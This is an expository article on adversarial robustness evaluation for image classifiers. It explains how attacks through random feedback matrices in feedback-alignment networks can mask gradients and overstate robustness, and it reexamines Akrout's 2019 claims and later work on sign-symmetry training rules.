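# How the attacker's gradient path changes measured adversarial robustness: exact gradients, random feedback matrices and surrogates

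## Gradient attacks, attacker knowledge and what a robustness score measures

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when an attacker alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a score for each of several classes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. To measure robustness, researchers run an attack on a set of test images and calculate the network's robust accuracy under that attack, which is the share of images it still classifies correctly.

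The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the strongest attacks mostly rely on its gradient with respect to the input. For every pixel, this gradient gives the direction and rate at which changing the pixel raises the loss. The attacker computes it by working backward from the error at the output through the layers to the pixels. Using the network's own weights for this gives the exact gradient, while using anything else in their place gives an approximation. If the approximation is bad enough, the image stays correctly classified, and a network with no robustness gets the same high score as a robust one.

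### The attacker's budget and knowledge

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Capability is usually limited by a perturbation size, ε, which is the most that any pixel may change. The value of ε depends on the pixel scale, and papers use both the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files and a scale from 0 to 1. An ε of 8 on the first is about 0.031 on the second. What counts as a small change also depends on the images. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each pixel is more or less either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits after quite large changes. An ε of 0.25 or 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale is normal for MNIST but would be very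 large for photographs.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a separate network, called a surrogate, and then tries them on the target. This often works because an example that fools one network tends to fool others, even those with a different architecture and training data. Carlini and colleagues want defences tested against white-box attackers, following the old cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. A defence that is robust against an attacker who knows everything is also robust against one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

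### One step and many steps

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced along with an argument about why it should work. It moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

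Here J is the loss, θ the weights, x the image and y its true label. In a linear model with weight vector w, a perturbation η changes the output by the dot product of w and η. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the output increases most when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the output then changes by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. For a linear classifier, FGSM gives exactly the worst perturbation within the limit. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell threes from sevens, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. They argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. At the same ε, FGSM fooled a deeper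 network on 89.4 percent of the MNIST test digits.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. It takes small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back inside the allowed range:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for this pulling back, called projection. PGD usually begins at a random point within ε of the image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the attack as a maximisation problem, the search for the highest loss within the ε-limit. They tested how well PGD solves it by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at many different points, but with similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who uses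 only gradients of the loss will find significantly better points than PGD does. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still called PGD the standard benchmark attack. However, the conjecture does not cover attackers who run PGD with anything other than the gradients of the network under attack.

### The backward path, and what can replace it

A network with two hidden layers is enough to show where the choice arises. In the notation of Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the forward pass is

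$$a_1 = W_1 x + b_1,\quad h_1 = f(a_1),\qquad a_2 = W_2 h_1 + b_2,\quad h_2 = f(a_2),\qquad \hat{y} = f_y(W_3 h_2 + b_3)$$

where the W's are weight matrices, the b's are biases and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. With a logistic output and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output layer is just the error, e = ŷ − y. The chain rule then carries it back to the pixels, with ⊙ for element-by-element multiplication:

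$$\delta_2 = (W_3^{T} e)\odot f'(a_2),\qquad \delta_1 = (W_2^{T}\delta_2)\odot f'(a_1),\qquad \nabla_x J = W_1^{T}\delta_1$$

A unit in a lower layer affects the loss through every unit it feeds, in proportion to the connecting weights. Backpropagation therefore computes its error signal by summing the error signals of those units, weighted by the same connections, which means multiplying by the transpose of the forward weight matrix. An attack that uses this backward pass is an exact-gradient attack.

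Training needs only δ₁ and δ₂, because the update to the first weight matrix is proportional to δ₁xᵀ. Only the attacker needs to compute the last product, W₁ᵀδ₁.

Neuroscientists had a reason to want the transposes gone. If the brain learned by backpropagation, the neurons that carry errors backward would need an exact copy of the synaptic strengths in the forward direction, and nobody knows a mechanism that could deliver one. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem, and Francis Crick raised a similar worry. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, showed that the copy is unnecessary, at least for simple tasks. Their rule, feedback alignment (FA), puts a fixed random matrix B, a feedback matrix, wherever backpropagation has a transpose:

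$$\delta_2 = (B_2 e)\odot f'(a_2),\qquad \delta_1 = (B_1\delta_2)\odot f'(a_1)$$

Nøkland's direct feedback alignment (DFA) sends the output error to each layer separately, without passing through the layers between:

$$\delta_2 = (B_2 e)\odot f'(a_2),\qquad \delta_1 = (B_1 e)\odot f'(a_1)$$

It is surprising that this works, because at the start of training the teaching signal from B is at about 90 degrees to the one backpropagation would send, so it carries almost no information about the right direction. But B is part of every update to the lower weights, which affect the activity that reaches the upper layer, and that activity is part of the upper layer's updates. The forward weights therefore drift toward the transpose of B, and the angle shrinks, though it never reached zero in the experiments of Lillicrap and colleagues. Their FA network ended with a test error of 2.1 percent on MNIST,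 compared with 2.4 percent for backpropagation. *Align, then memorise* (2020) credits them with the first theoretical account of this alignment, for two-layer linear networks.

FA works much less well in larger networks. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and got a test error of 97.4 percent with FA, compared with 30.1 percent with backpropagation. In most layers, the angle between the FA signal and the exact one stayed above 80 degrees.

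An attacker can use any of these backward paths. Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, notes that an attacker can compute the FGSM perturbation through either the transposed forward weights or random feedback weights. An attack through the random weights is a feedback-matrix attack. The FA and DFA equations stop at the first hidden layer, so to reach the pixels the attacker must either use W₁ᵀ, which makes the last step exact, or add another random matrix, B₀. Because B₀ played no part in training, W₁ was never pushed to align with it. Akrout does not specify which matrix was used for this last step.

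An attacker can replace the exact gradient with one computed through feedback matrices, with a surrogate gradient, or with the gradient of a surrogate model. A surrogate gradient uses a smooth derivative in place of one that is zero or undefined. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real forward pass but, in the backward pass, differentiates a smooth approximation of whichever layer blocks the gradient.

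The attacker's knowledge is therefore separate from the backward path the attack uses, and "white-box" refers only to the knowledge. An attacker who has every weight of an FA network can still send the error back through B, perhaps because the training code already does so. This attack is white-box by any usual definition, but it doesn't use the attacker's most valuable information, the transposed weights that give the exact gradient. Even with full knowledge, the transposes aren't always the best choice, because a good substitute works better than the exact gradient when a layer has no usable derivative.

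### What a wrong direction costs

How poor can a substitute be before the attack fails? A small calculation gives a feeling for it. Take an MNIST image with 784 pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, and define the classification margin as the network's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. The label flips when the margin drops below zero. Suppose that the margin is 1.5, that its gradient with respect to the pixels has a mean absolute value of 0.01, and that ε is 0.3. (Attacking the margin instead of the loss changes only the vector that enters the backward pass at the output. The rest of the path is the same.)

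To first order, a step of −ε times the sign of the exact gradient g lowers the margin by

$$\epsilon\sum_i |g_i| = 0.3 \times 784 \times 0.01 \approx 2.35$$

which is the εmn of Goodfellow and colleagues. The margin goes from 1.5 to about −0.85, and the label flips.

Now let the attacker use a substitute gradient h at an angle θ to g. The drop in the margin becomes ε times the sum of gᵢ sign(hᵢ), and where the two gradients disagree about a sign, the pixel moves the wrong way. If the components of the two are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, their correlation is cos θ, and one can split each gᵢ into a part proportional to hᵢ and a remainder independent of it. The remainder contributes nothing on average. The proportional part contributes cos θ times the mean absolute value of g. So the expected drop is cos θ times what the exact gradient achieves:

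$$\mathbb{E}(\text{drop}) = \epsilon\, m\, n \cos\theta$$

At 80 degrees, an angle that FA exceeded in most layers of the ImageNet network, the expected drop is 0.41. The margin falls from 1.5 to 1.09, and the network looks robust. At 90 degrees the expected drop is zero, with a typical fluctuation of about 0.1 in either direction. The label flips only if the angle is under about 50 degrees. Real gradients need not be Gaussian, so the cosine gives only an approximate estimate of the drop.

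An attacker should also expect an angle near 90 degrees by default, because any two independent vectors in a high-dimensional space are roughly orthogonal. In 784 dimensions, the angle typically differs from 90 degrees by about two degrees. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* uses this near-orthogonality as the baseline for testing whether a learning rule approximates backpropagation.

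The feedback in an FA network can be good enough to train with but nearly useless for an attack, for example when it is 85 degrees from the true gradient. Nøkland's analysis shows that a small step in any direction within 90 degrees of steepest descent still lowers the loss. Training can take thousands of these steps with no ε to stay within, and it changes the forward weights so that they come to suit the feedback. An attacker can't change the weights and has to keep the perturbation within a fixed ε.

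Repeating the step doesn't help either, as long as the network is nearly linear around the image. The derivatives f′ then hardly change between steps, the error at the output changes mostly in size, and fixed feedback matrices return the same signs at every iteration. PGD therefore moves straight to the corner of the allowed range that FGSM would reach, and the projection keeps it there, so forty steps at 80 degrees give the same 0.41 as one.

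Independent errors behave quite differently. Suppose the attacker could draw a fresh substitute each time, always at 80 degrees to the exact gradient but with errors unrelated to those of the previous draw. When one averages the draws, the correct component adds up and the errors partly cancel. The average of 25 lies at about 49 degrees and lowers the margin by 1.56, just enough to flip the label. The average of 100 lies at about 30 degrees and lowers it by 2.05. (At exactly 90 degrees there is no correct component, and averaging achieves nothing.)

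The assumption of near-linearity may not hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and argues that this refutes the linear explanation. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations whose dot product with the original gradient was negative. So the 2.35 is only a first-order estimate. Curvature will also make the direction of a fixed-matrix attack vary a little from step to step. But the attack uses the same matrices at every step, so there is little reason to expect their errors to cancel as the errors from fresh matrices do.

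### Why a robustness score is an upper bound

An image is robust in the worst case if the network classifies it correctly under every perturbation within ε. An attack tests only the one perturbation it finds, so robust accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46 percent accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64 percent against transfer attacks. Both figures are upper bounds on the network's worst-case accuracy, but only the 46 percent figure is of much use for estimating it.

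Using several attacks gives a tighter bound, provided the tester combines the results image by image. If one attack fools the network on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, the measured accuracy is 50 percent under each attack alone, but the worst-case accuracy is zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks, applies this rule automatically. Carlini and colleagues also recommend adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence, because an attack that works well on ordinary networks may fail on a new design for reasons unrelated to robustness.

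*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when a whole field relies on such bounds. It defines the true adversarial risk L as the average, over images, of the highest loss within ε of each image. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so evaluations instead use the loss at whatever point an attack finds, which gives an estimate L̂. Unlike a classifier's ordinary test error, L̂ is a biased estimate. It lies below L by an amount that depends on the attack, and testing on more images makes it more precise without removing the bias. The paper calls the gap L − L̂ the model's obscurity to that attack.

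Papers report L̂, so designers of defences end up improving it as a proxy for the objective they care about. They can improve it by removing adversarial examples or by making them hard for the usual attacks to find. Uesato and colleagues suspected that many published defences had only made adversarial examples harder to find, and attacked several of these defences again.

Their main tool, SPSA, needs no backward path. It picks a random pattern v of +1s and −1s over the pixels, evaluates the loss at x + δv and x − δv for a small δ, and uses the difference to estimate the slope along v. A single estimate is nearly useless, since in the worked example it would lie about 88 degrees from the exact gradient. But the errors are independent, so the average of 784 estimates would lie about 45 degrees from the exact gradient and lower the margin by 1.66.

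| Defence | Data, ε (0–255 scale) | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before classification | ImageNet, 2 | 15% (transfer) | 0% (SPSA) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% (fixed ensemble as surrogate) | 1% (gradients averaged over the randomness) |
| PixelDefend, which moves images toward the training data | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% (transfer) | 10% (SPSA) |
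| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% (transfer) | 0% (PGD) |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% (PGD) | 51% (SPSA) |

The denoiser, a network that cleans up an image before passing it to the classifier, had won a competition against more than a hundred black-box attacks. Its designers also reported a "white-box" evaluation, in which the attacker had complete knowledge of the system but used the wrong gradient path, computing adversarial examples on the classifier without the denoiser. Every part of the system was differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues could run PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. This reduced accuracy from 75 percent to zero.

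Against adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples as PGD generates them, SPSA instead did slightly worse than PGD. It succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2 percent of the images. The paper describes this as far from conclusive, but it is what one would hope to see if the gradients were sound.

### Gradient masking and its five warning signs

Gradient masking occurs when gradients mislead the attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. A designer can cause it deliberately, for instance by adding a step that has no derivative, or accidentally, through numerical problems or training itself. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of that year, whose designers all claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and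 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of those completely and one partially. They also list five behaviours that should make a tester suspect gradient masking.

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. An iterated white-box attack is strictly the stronger of the two, so if it does worse, its search has probably got stuck at a local optimum.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker has everything that the black-box attacker has and the weights as well. If the extra knowledge makes the attack worse, the gradients that come from it are misleading.
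3. An attack with no limit on ε falls short of 100 percent success. Without a limit the attacker can turn the image into any other image, including one of a different class, so no classifier has any robustness left. In the worked example the exact gradient needs an ε of only 0.19 to flip the label. A substitute at 80 degrees would need 1.10, which is more than the distance from black to white.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. The authors have brute force in mind, 100,000 random points or more within the limit. In the worked example the best of 100,000 random sign patterns would lower the margin by less than 0.5, against 2.35 for the exact gradient. When luck beats the gradient, something is wrong with the gradient.
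5. A larger ε does not bring more success. Every perturbation that a small ε permits, a larger one permits too, so a competent attack can only gain. A flat curve means that the attack is wasting its budget.

Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may not catch every case of masking. A tester who makes only some of the comparisons can also miss a case that the list would catch, because each sign is a difference between two attacks or two budgets and appears only if the tester runs both. In the nearly linear example, FGSM and PGD through the same fixed matrices both lower the margin by 0.41, so comparing one step with many would show nothing unusual. Raising ε would expose the failure, since even the full distance from black to white would not flip the label. A black-box attack such as SPSA or an attack through the transposed weights would also expose it.

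## Feedback alignment networks attacked through their own random feedback

Before running the experiments presented at a 2019 NeurIPS workshop, Akrout reasonably suspected that attacks using the rough gradients of feedback alignment would often fail. To Akrout's knowledge, nobody had yet attacked a deep network trained without weight transport.

The suspicion is about the attack, but the abstract attributes the result to the network and describes deep networks trained with FA as having "actual robustness". It reports an adversarial accuracy on MNIST of 98 percent for these networks, compared with 0.03 percent for networks trained with backpropagation.

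All the experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, which slides the same few filters across the whole image. Akrout trained it with backpropagation and with FA, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and raised ε from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One of the three attacks was FGSM. Another was the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD started from the image itself instead of a random point. The last was MI-FGSM, which adds momentum by keeping a running sum g of past gradients:

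$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^t, y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x^t, y)\rVert},\qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

BIM and MI-FGSM ran for 10 iterations, with μ = 0.8. Akrout also tried the examples from each network on the other.

| Gradients from | Network under attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation network | Backpropagation network | Accuracy falls to 0% | Accuracy falls |
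| FA network | FA network | Accuracy stays near 97% | Accuracy falls, but more slowly |
| Backpropagation network | FA network | Examples fool it | Examples fool it |
| FA network | Backpropagation network | Examples do not fool it | Examples fool it increasingly as ε grows |

### Transfer results and the missing experiment

The FA network kept 97 percent accuracy when attacked through its own FA gradients, but adversarial examples made on a different network fooled it. So adversarial examples for it exist, and the attack through FA gradients failed to find them. A transfer attack that outperforms a white-box attack is also a warning sign of gradient masking. The FA network's worst-case accuracy is at most its accuracy under the transfer attack.

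Akrout reports as a separate finding that FA networks "generate non-transferable adversarial examples" on MNIST, since the images did not fool the backpropagation network. But they did not fool the FA network either, so they were hardly adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, where the FA attack was somewhat effective against the FA network, its examples also worked on the backpropagation network.

Akrout's concluding discussion is more carefully worded than the abstract. It describes FA networks as robust to adversarial examples "generated with FA", which is roughly what the MNIST experiment measured.

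None of the four combinations in the table is an exact-gradient attack on the FA network. Someone still needs to attack the network through its own transposed weights, which requires no new method. The feedback matrices take no part in classification, so a trained FA network is an ordinary network with unusual weights. One can copy those weights into a standard implementation of the same architecture and compute the exact gradient with the usual software.

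Lance and Kieu (2026), in *Biological Plausibility and Representational Alignment of Feedback Alignment in Convolutional Networks*, copied every trained network into a standard backpropagation architecture so that the gradients would be comparable. They did this to find which filters matter most for recognising dogs, and did not run an adversarial attack.

Their results also suggest that the experiment could go either way. They compared the internal activity of FA and backpropagation networks on CIFAR-10, using a similarity measure on which identical representations score 1. For the better of their two FA networks, the similarity was 0.72 in the first layer and only 0.06 in the last. FA leads to quite different weights, which could be somewhat more robust. If attacks with exact gradients reduced the FA network's accuracy as steeply as the backpropagation network's, Akrout's claim would lose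 most of its support. If the FA network's accuracy fell less steeply, and gradient-free attacks showed the same difference, that would be evidence of real robustness.

### The feedback matrix that trains nothing

FA trains small networks well on MNIST, and its feedback becomes a fairly good guide to the true gradient there. Yet an attack through that feedback achieves nothing, probably because of the last step of the backward path, from the first layer to the pixels.

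Take the network with two hidden layers from the previous section and, to keep the algebra short, leave out the activation derivatives. With learning rate η, FA changes the weights by

$$\Delta W_3 = -\eta\, e\, h_2^T,\qquad \Delta W_2 = -\eta\, \delta_2 h_1^T,\qquad \Delta W_1 = -\eta\, \delta_1 x^T$$

where δ₂ = B₂e and δ₁ = B₁δ₂. Suppose that the network sees the same image twice and makes about the same error both times. The first update to W₂ changes the activity h₂ at the second viewing by −η|h₁|²B₂e. The next update to W₃ multiplies the error by this changed activity, so it contains, among other terms,

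$$+\,\eta^2 |h_1|^2\, e\,e^T B_2^T$$

Multiplying this term entry by entry with B₂ᵀ and summing the products gives η²|h₁|²|B₂e|², which can't be negative, so the term pushes W₃ toward B₂ᵀ. The same thing happens one layer down. The update to W₁ changes h₁ by −η|x|²B₁δ₂, and W₂ then gains a term η²|x|²δ₂δ₂ᵀB₁ᵀ, which pushes it toward B₁ᵀ.

W₁ would move toward the transpose of B₀, the matrix between the first layer and the pixels, only if the activity that feeds W₁ changed by something proportional to −B₀δ₁. That activity is the image, which training doesn't alter. B₀ appears in none of the three updates, so replacing it with any other matrix and repeating the training would produce exactly the same network.

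Even if the upper feedback matrices had aligned perfectly, so that δ₁ was exactly the error signal of backpropagation, the attacker would compute B₀δ₁ instead of the true input gradient W₁ᵀδ₁. Because B₀ is random and independent of W₁, B₀δ₁ is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, as a random direction in 784 dimensions would be. Multiplying by B₀ therefore loses all the information that the feedback carried down to the first layer.

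Convolutional layers complicate this a little. Lance and Kieu distinguish between applying FA to them with one large dense random matrix and with random filters of the same shape as the forward filters. The version of LeNet used for MNIST in *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021) has six 5-by-5-pixel filters in its first layer, or 150 weights. Two random vectors of 150 numbers typically lie about five degrees from a right angle, so random filters could align with the real ones slightly better than random vectors in 784 dimensions typically would. They could equally well point slightly away from the real ones, and because the same filters apply to every image, the attack would then tend to make the network more confident in the right answer.

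*Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014), an early version of the work by Lillicrap and colleagues, gives the original rule. For a network with one hidden layer, the rule's only feedback matrix leads from the output to that layer, so the rule has no matrix like B₀.

Software often includes the extra matrix anyway, because programmers find it convenient to build every layer the same way. In *module.py*, part of Frenkel and Lefebvre's (2019) published code for training with random feedback, each FA layer has a wrapper that draws its own random matrix. The wrapper uses this matrix only when the layer's input is flagged as needing a gradient. During training, the inputs of the upper layers are flagged because there are trainable weights below them, but the images normally are not. A wrapper around the first layer would therefore never use its matrix during training.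 An attack has to flag the image, which makes the wrapper use this matrix to compute the "gradient".

The first layer in *Feedback Alignment*, a tutorial for the programming language Julia, also has a random feedback matrix that leads from the 128 hidden units back to the 784 pixels, separate from its 784 by 128 matrix of forward weights. The training loop takes gradients only for the network's parameters, so the about 100,000 random numbers in the feedback matrix have no effect on the trained weights. The network reaches 96 percent accuracy on the MNIST test set.

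Neither of these is Akrout's code, so the attack in Akrout's experiments may have gone through an idle matrix of this kind or through W₁ᵀ. An attack through W₁ᵀ, with reasonably well-aligned feedback above it, should have had at least some success on MNIST. The attack had none, so the idle matrix is more plausible, but this is an inference from the result.

In a convolutional network, the feedback filters in the layers above the idle matrix can also distort the attacker's gradient. When Lance and Kieu trained with random feedback filters on CIFAR-10, the forward and feedback weights agreed in sign only about half the time, as expected by chance, and the angles to the true gradient stayed high in the convolutional layers. An attacker who used W₁ᵀ for the last step would still pass on a poor signal from the layers above.

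### The grey-image test

If ε is large enough, one can tell that an attack has failed without knowing anything about its gradients. When pixels run from 0 to 1, every value is within 0.5 of the midpoint, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) tests for gradient masking with an attack at this ε, and expects a network with sound gradients to have 0 percent accuracy.

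At ε = 0.5, an attacker can replace all 10,000 MNIST test images with the same grey square, and the network must then give them all the same label. The most common digit, 1, makes up about 11 percent of the images, so no network's worst-case accuracy can be higher than that. At ε = 1, the attacker can change any image into any other, so worst-case accuracy is zero for every network that doesn't always give the same answer.

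Akrout reports about 97 percent accuracy for all ε up to 1. On a 0-to-1 scale, this would mean that the attack failed by at least 86 percentage points at ε = 0.5 and by 97 at ε = 1. This conclusion does not depend on how the FA network was trained.

However, the test depends on the pixel scale, which the paper does not state. If pixels ran from −1 to 1, the attacker would need ε = 1 to reach uniform grey, which is still within Akrout's range. Many programs instead subtract the average MNIST pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31. On that scale, ε = 1 is 0.31 of the distance from black to white, so the attacker could not reach grey and the test would be uninformative. An accuracy of 97 percent would still be suspicious, because FGSM at 0.25 of that distance made Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassify most of the digits. A scale of 0 to 255 is very unlikely,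 since ε = 1 would then be almost imperceptible and the backpropagation network's accuracy probably would not have fallen to zero.

The scale also matters for CIFAR-10, where the abstract describes the FA network's advantage as significant "particularly for small perturbations of magnitude less than ½". If pixels ran from 0 to 1, a perturbation of ½ could turn the whole photograph a uniform gray. The smallest nonzero ε in the experiment, 0.1, would be about three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the experiment wouldn't test perturbations too small for people to see.

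The CIFAR-10 comparison is also difficult to interpret because FA networks usually start with much lower accuracy on these images. Those of Lance and Kieu got 36 and 40 percent right without any attack, compared with 76 percent for backpropagation. A network that starts low has fewer correct answers to lose, and its curve can fall more slowly for that reason alone. Akrout also doesn't report how much accuracy each network loses to random noise of the same size. This control would help because a large enough perturbation damages a photograph whatever its direction.

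### Did the attack change the images at all?

An idle feedback matrix explains why an attack would do no better than random noise, but even random noise at ε = 1 should lower accuracy substantially. If pixels are on a 0-to-1 scale and the code clips them to that range, FGSM at ε = 1 makes each pixel black or white according to the sign of its gradient. This erases almost all of the digit, so it is hard to believe that a network would classify 97 percent of these images correctly.

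Perhaps the code let pixels leave the valid range, which would leave the digit present under the noise. In the previous section's worked example, a random pattern at ε = 1 typically shifts the margin by about 0.35, which is harmless when the margin is 1.5. But MI-FGSM, as Akrout prints it, takes ten full steps of size ε and never clips the result. If the direction stayed the same, the typical shift would be about 3.5 and roughly a third of the labels would flip, yet the paper reports no drop for this attack either.

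The simplest explanation that fits all the MNIST results may be that the attack left the images almost unchanged. This would also explain why the images from the FA network had no effect on the backpropagation network.

Vanishing gradients are one way this could happen. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout warn that gradients can vanish or explode when the backward weights stay fixed while the forward weights change, and Lance and Kieu describe the effect as exponential in the number of layers. But all three attacks use only the gradient's sign, so a gradient of 10⁻²⁰ moves a pixel as far as a gradient of 1. The gradient would have to be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which happens at around 10⁻⁴⁵ in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. LeNet has only about five layers of weights, so even if each one shrank the gradient a hundredfold, it would still be about 10⁻¹⁰.

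The rest could come from the output error or the activation derivatives. A very confident network has an output error close to zero, and units with a saturating activation function have derivatives close to zero. MI-FGSM is a problem for this explanation too, because it divides the gradient by its length. That division is undefined if the gradient is zero, so the code would have needed to handle that case separately. A programming error that kept the gradient from reaching the image would produce the same flat curve. Counting the zeros in the input gradient would show whether any of this happened, but Akrout doesn't report that count.

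The missing experiment, an attack through the transposed weights, would fail along with the attack through the feedback matrices if the output error or the activation derivatives had rounded to zero, because the exact gradient depends on them too. The tester would have to check the size of the exact gradient first and, if the output error had rounded to zero, attack the difference between the class scores instead of the loss.

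### The claim in later work

No one seems to have published a repeat of Akrout's MNIST experiment in which the attacker uses exact gradients. Later papers have tended to accept the explanation and extend the claim to related training rules. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout again suggest that noise in the gradients could make white-box attacks less effective, although in their tests FA did not improve robustness to Square, a query attack.

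Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025), in *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, take networks already trained with backpropagation and continue the training with feedback matrices that copy only the signs of the forward weights. They attribute the resulting networks' robustness to the rule's "independence from precise gradient computation". This explanation works only if the attacker also computes gradients through the sign matrices, but an attacker does not have to. They also set out to show that the networks remain as vulnerable as ordinary ones to attacks that use no gradients. They interpret this pattern as a benefit of the training rule, whereas Athalye and colleagues, whom they cite for their experimental set-up, would take it as a reason to distrust the gradients.

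*Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (Hamzaoui and Baghdadi, 2025) describes the robustness of such rules as "intrinsic" and uses a search program to choose a rule for each layer. Its FA code comes from BioTorch, Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout's software library. Its PGD attack is also weak for a reason unrelated to feedback. The attack starts from a random point within ε = 0.35 of the image and takes ten steps of 2/255, so it can move each pixel by at most 0.08 from its starting value. Most of the perturbation would therefore be random noise even if the gradients were exact.

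## Five feedback rules compared under gradient and query attacks

Akrout's 2019 experiments compared exact feedback with entirely random feedback, using only gradient attacks. Two years later, Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout trained one architecture with backpropagation and with five feedback rules, three of which copy part of the forward weights, and tested the networks against four gradient attacks and two gradient-free attacks. If feedback training makes a network robust, the network should resist both kinds of attack. If it only makes the attacker's gradient less accurate, gradient attacks should work better the more closely the feedback resembles the transposed weights, and gradient-free attacks should work whichever feedback rule is used.

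The experiments used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and the CIFAR-10 dataset. The networks were built with BioTorch, which runs on PyTorch, a framework for neural networks.

### Copying only the signs

In FA and DFA the feedback matrices are random and fixed. The other three rules keep the sign of each forward weight and replace its magnitude. Uniform sign-concordant feedback (uSF) gives every connection the same magnitude:

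$$B = \mathrm{sign}(W^T)$$

In practice a constant factor then scales the matrix to a suitable size. The other two sign rules use random magnitudes, taken from a matrix R:

$$B = |R| \odot \mathrm{sign}(W^T)$$

Batchwise random magnitude feedback (brSF) redraws R after every weight update, while fixed random magnitude feedback (frSF) draws it once, before training. Under all three rules, a feedback weight changes sign whenever the matching forward weight does, so the rules still need some weight transport, one bit per connection.

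Keeping only the signs of Wᵀ preserves much of its direction. If the forward weights are Gaussian with mean zero, the cosine of the angle between Wᵀ and its sign matrix is the mean absolute weight divided by the root mean square weight, or √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, which gives an angle of 37 degrees. Giving the signs random magnitudes multiplies the cosine by a second ratio of the same form, computed from those magnitudes. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout drew theirs from a uniform distribution, for which the ratio is about 0.87, so the cosine falls to 0.69 and the angle rises to 46 degrees. A random FA matrix starts at about 90 degrees to Wᵀ.

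The difference between 37 and 46 degrees grows with depth. In a plain stack of layers with random weights, the cosines multiply, so after five layers the error signal would be about 71 degrees off with uSF and 81 degrees off with brSF or frSF. The angle should be smaller in a ResNet because its skip connections carry the error around pairs of layers unchanged.

The test errors on unattacked images follow the same order. SGD and Adam are common methods for turning gradients into weight updates. Adam also adapts the step size for each weight.

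| Training rule | What the feedback copies | Test error with SGD | Test error with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | The full weights | 8.63% | 10.01% |
| uSF | Signs, equal magnitudes | 10.05% | 10.59% |
| brSF | Signs, redrawn random magnitudes | 11.02% | 11.08% |
| frSF | Signs, fixed random magnitudes | 11.20% | 11.22% |
| FA | Nothing | 32.16% | 29.59% |
| DFA | Nothing | 45.94% | 32.16% |

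These figures are given without any spread over repeated training runs, so the small differences among the sign rules may not mean much. The gap between the sign rules and the random ones is much larger, and it is larger still on ImageNet, where an 18-layer ResNet had an error of 30 percent with backpropagation, 35 to 37 percent with the sign rules and more than 80 percent with FA and DFA.

### Four attacks through the same backward path

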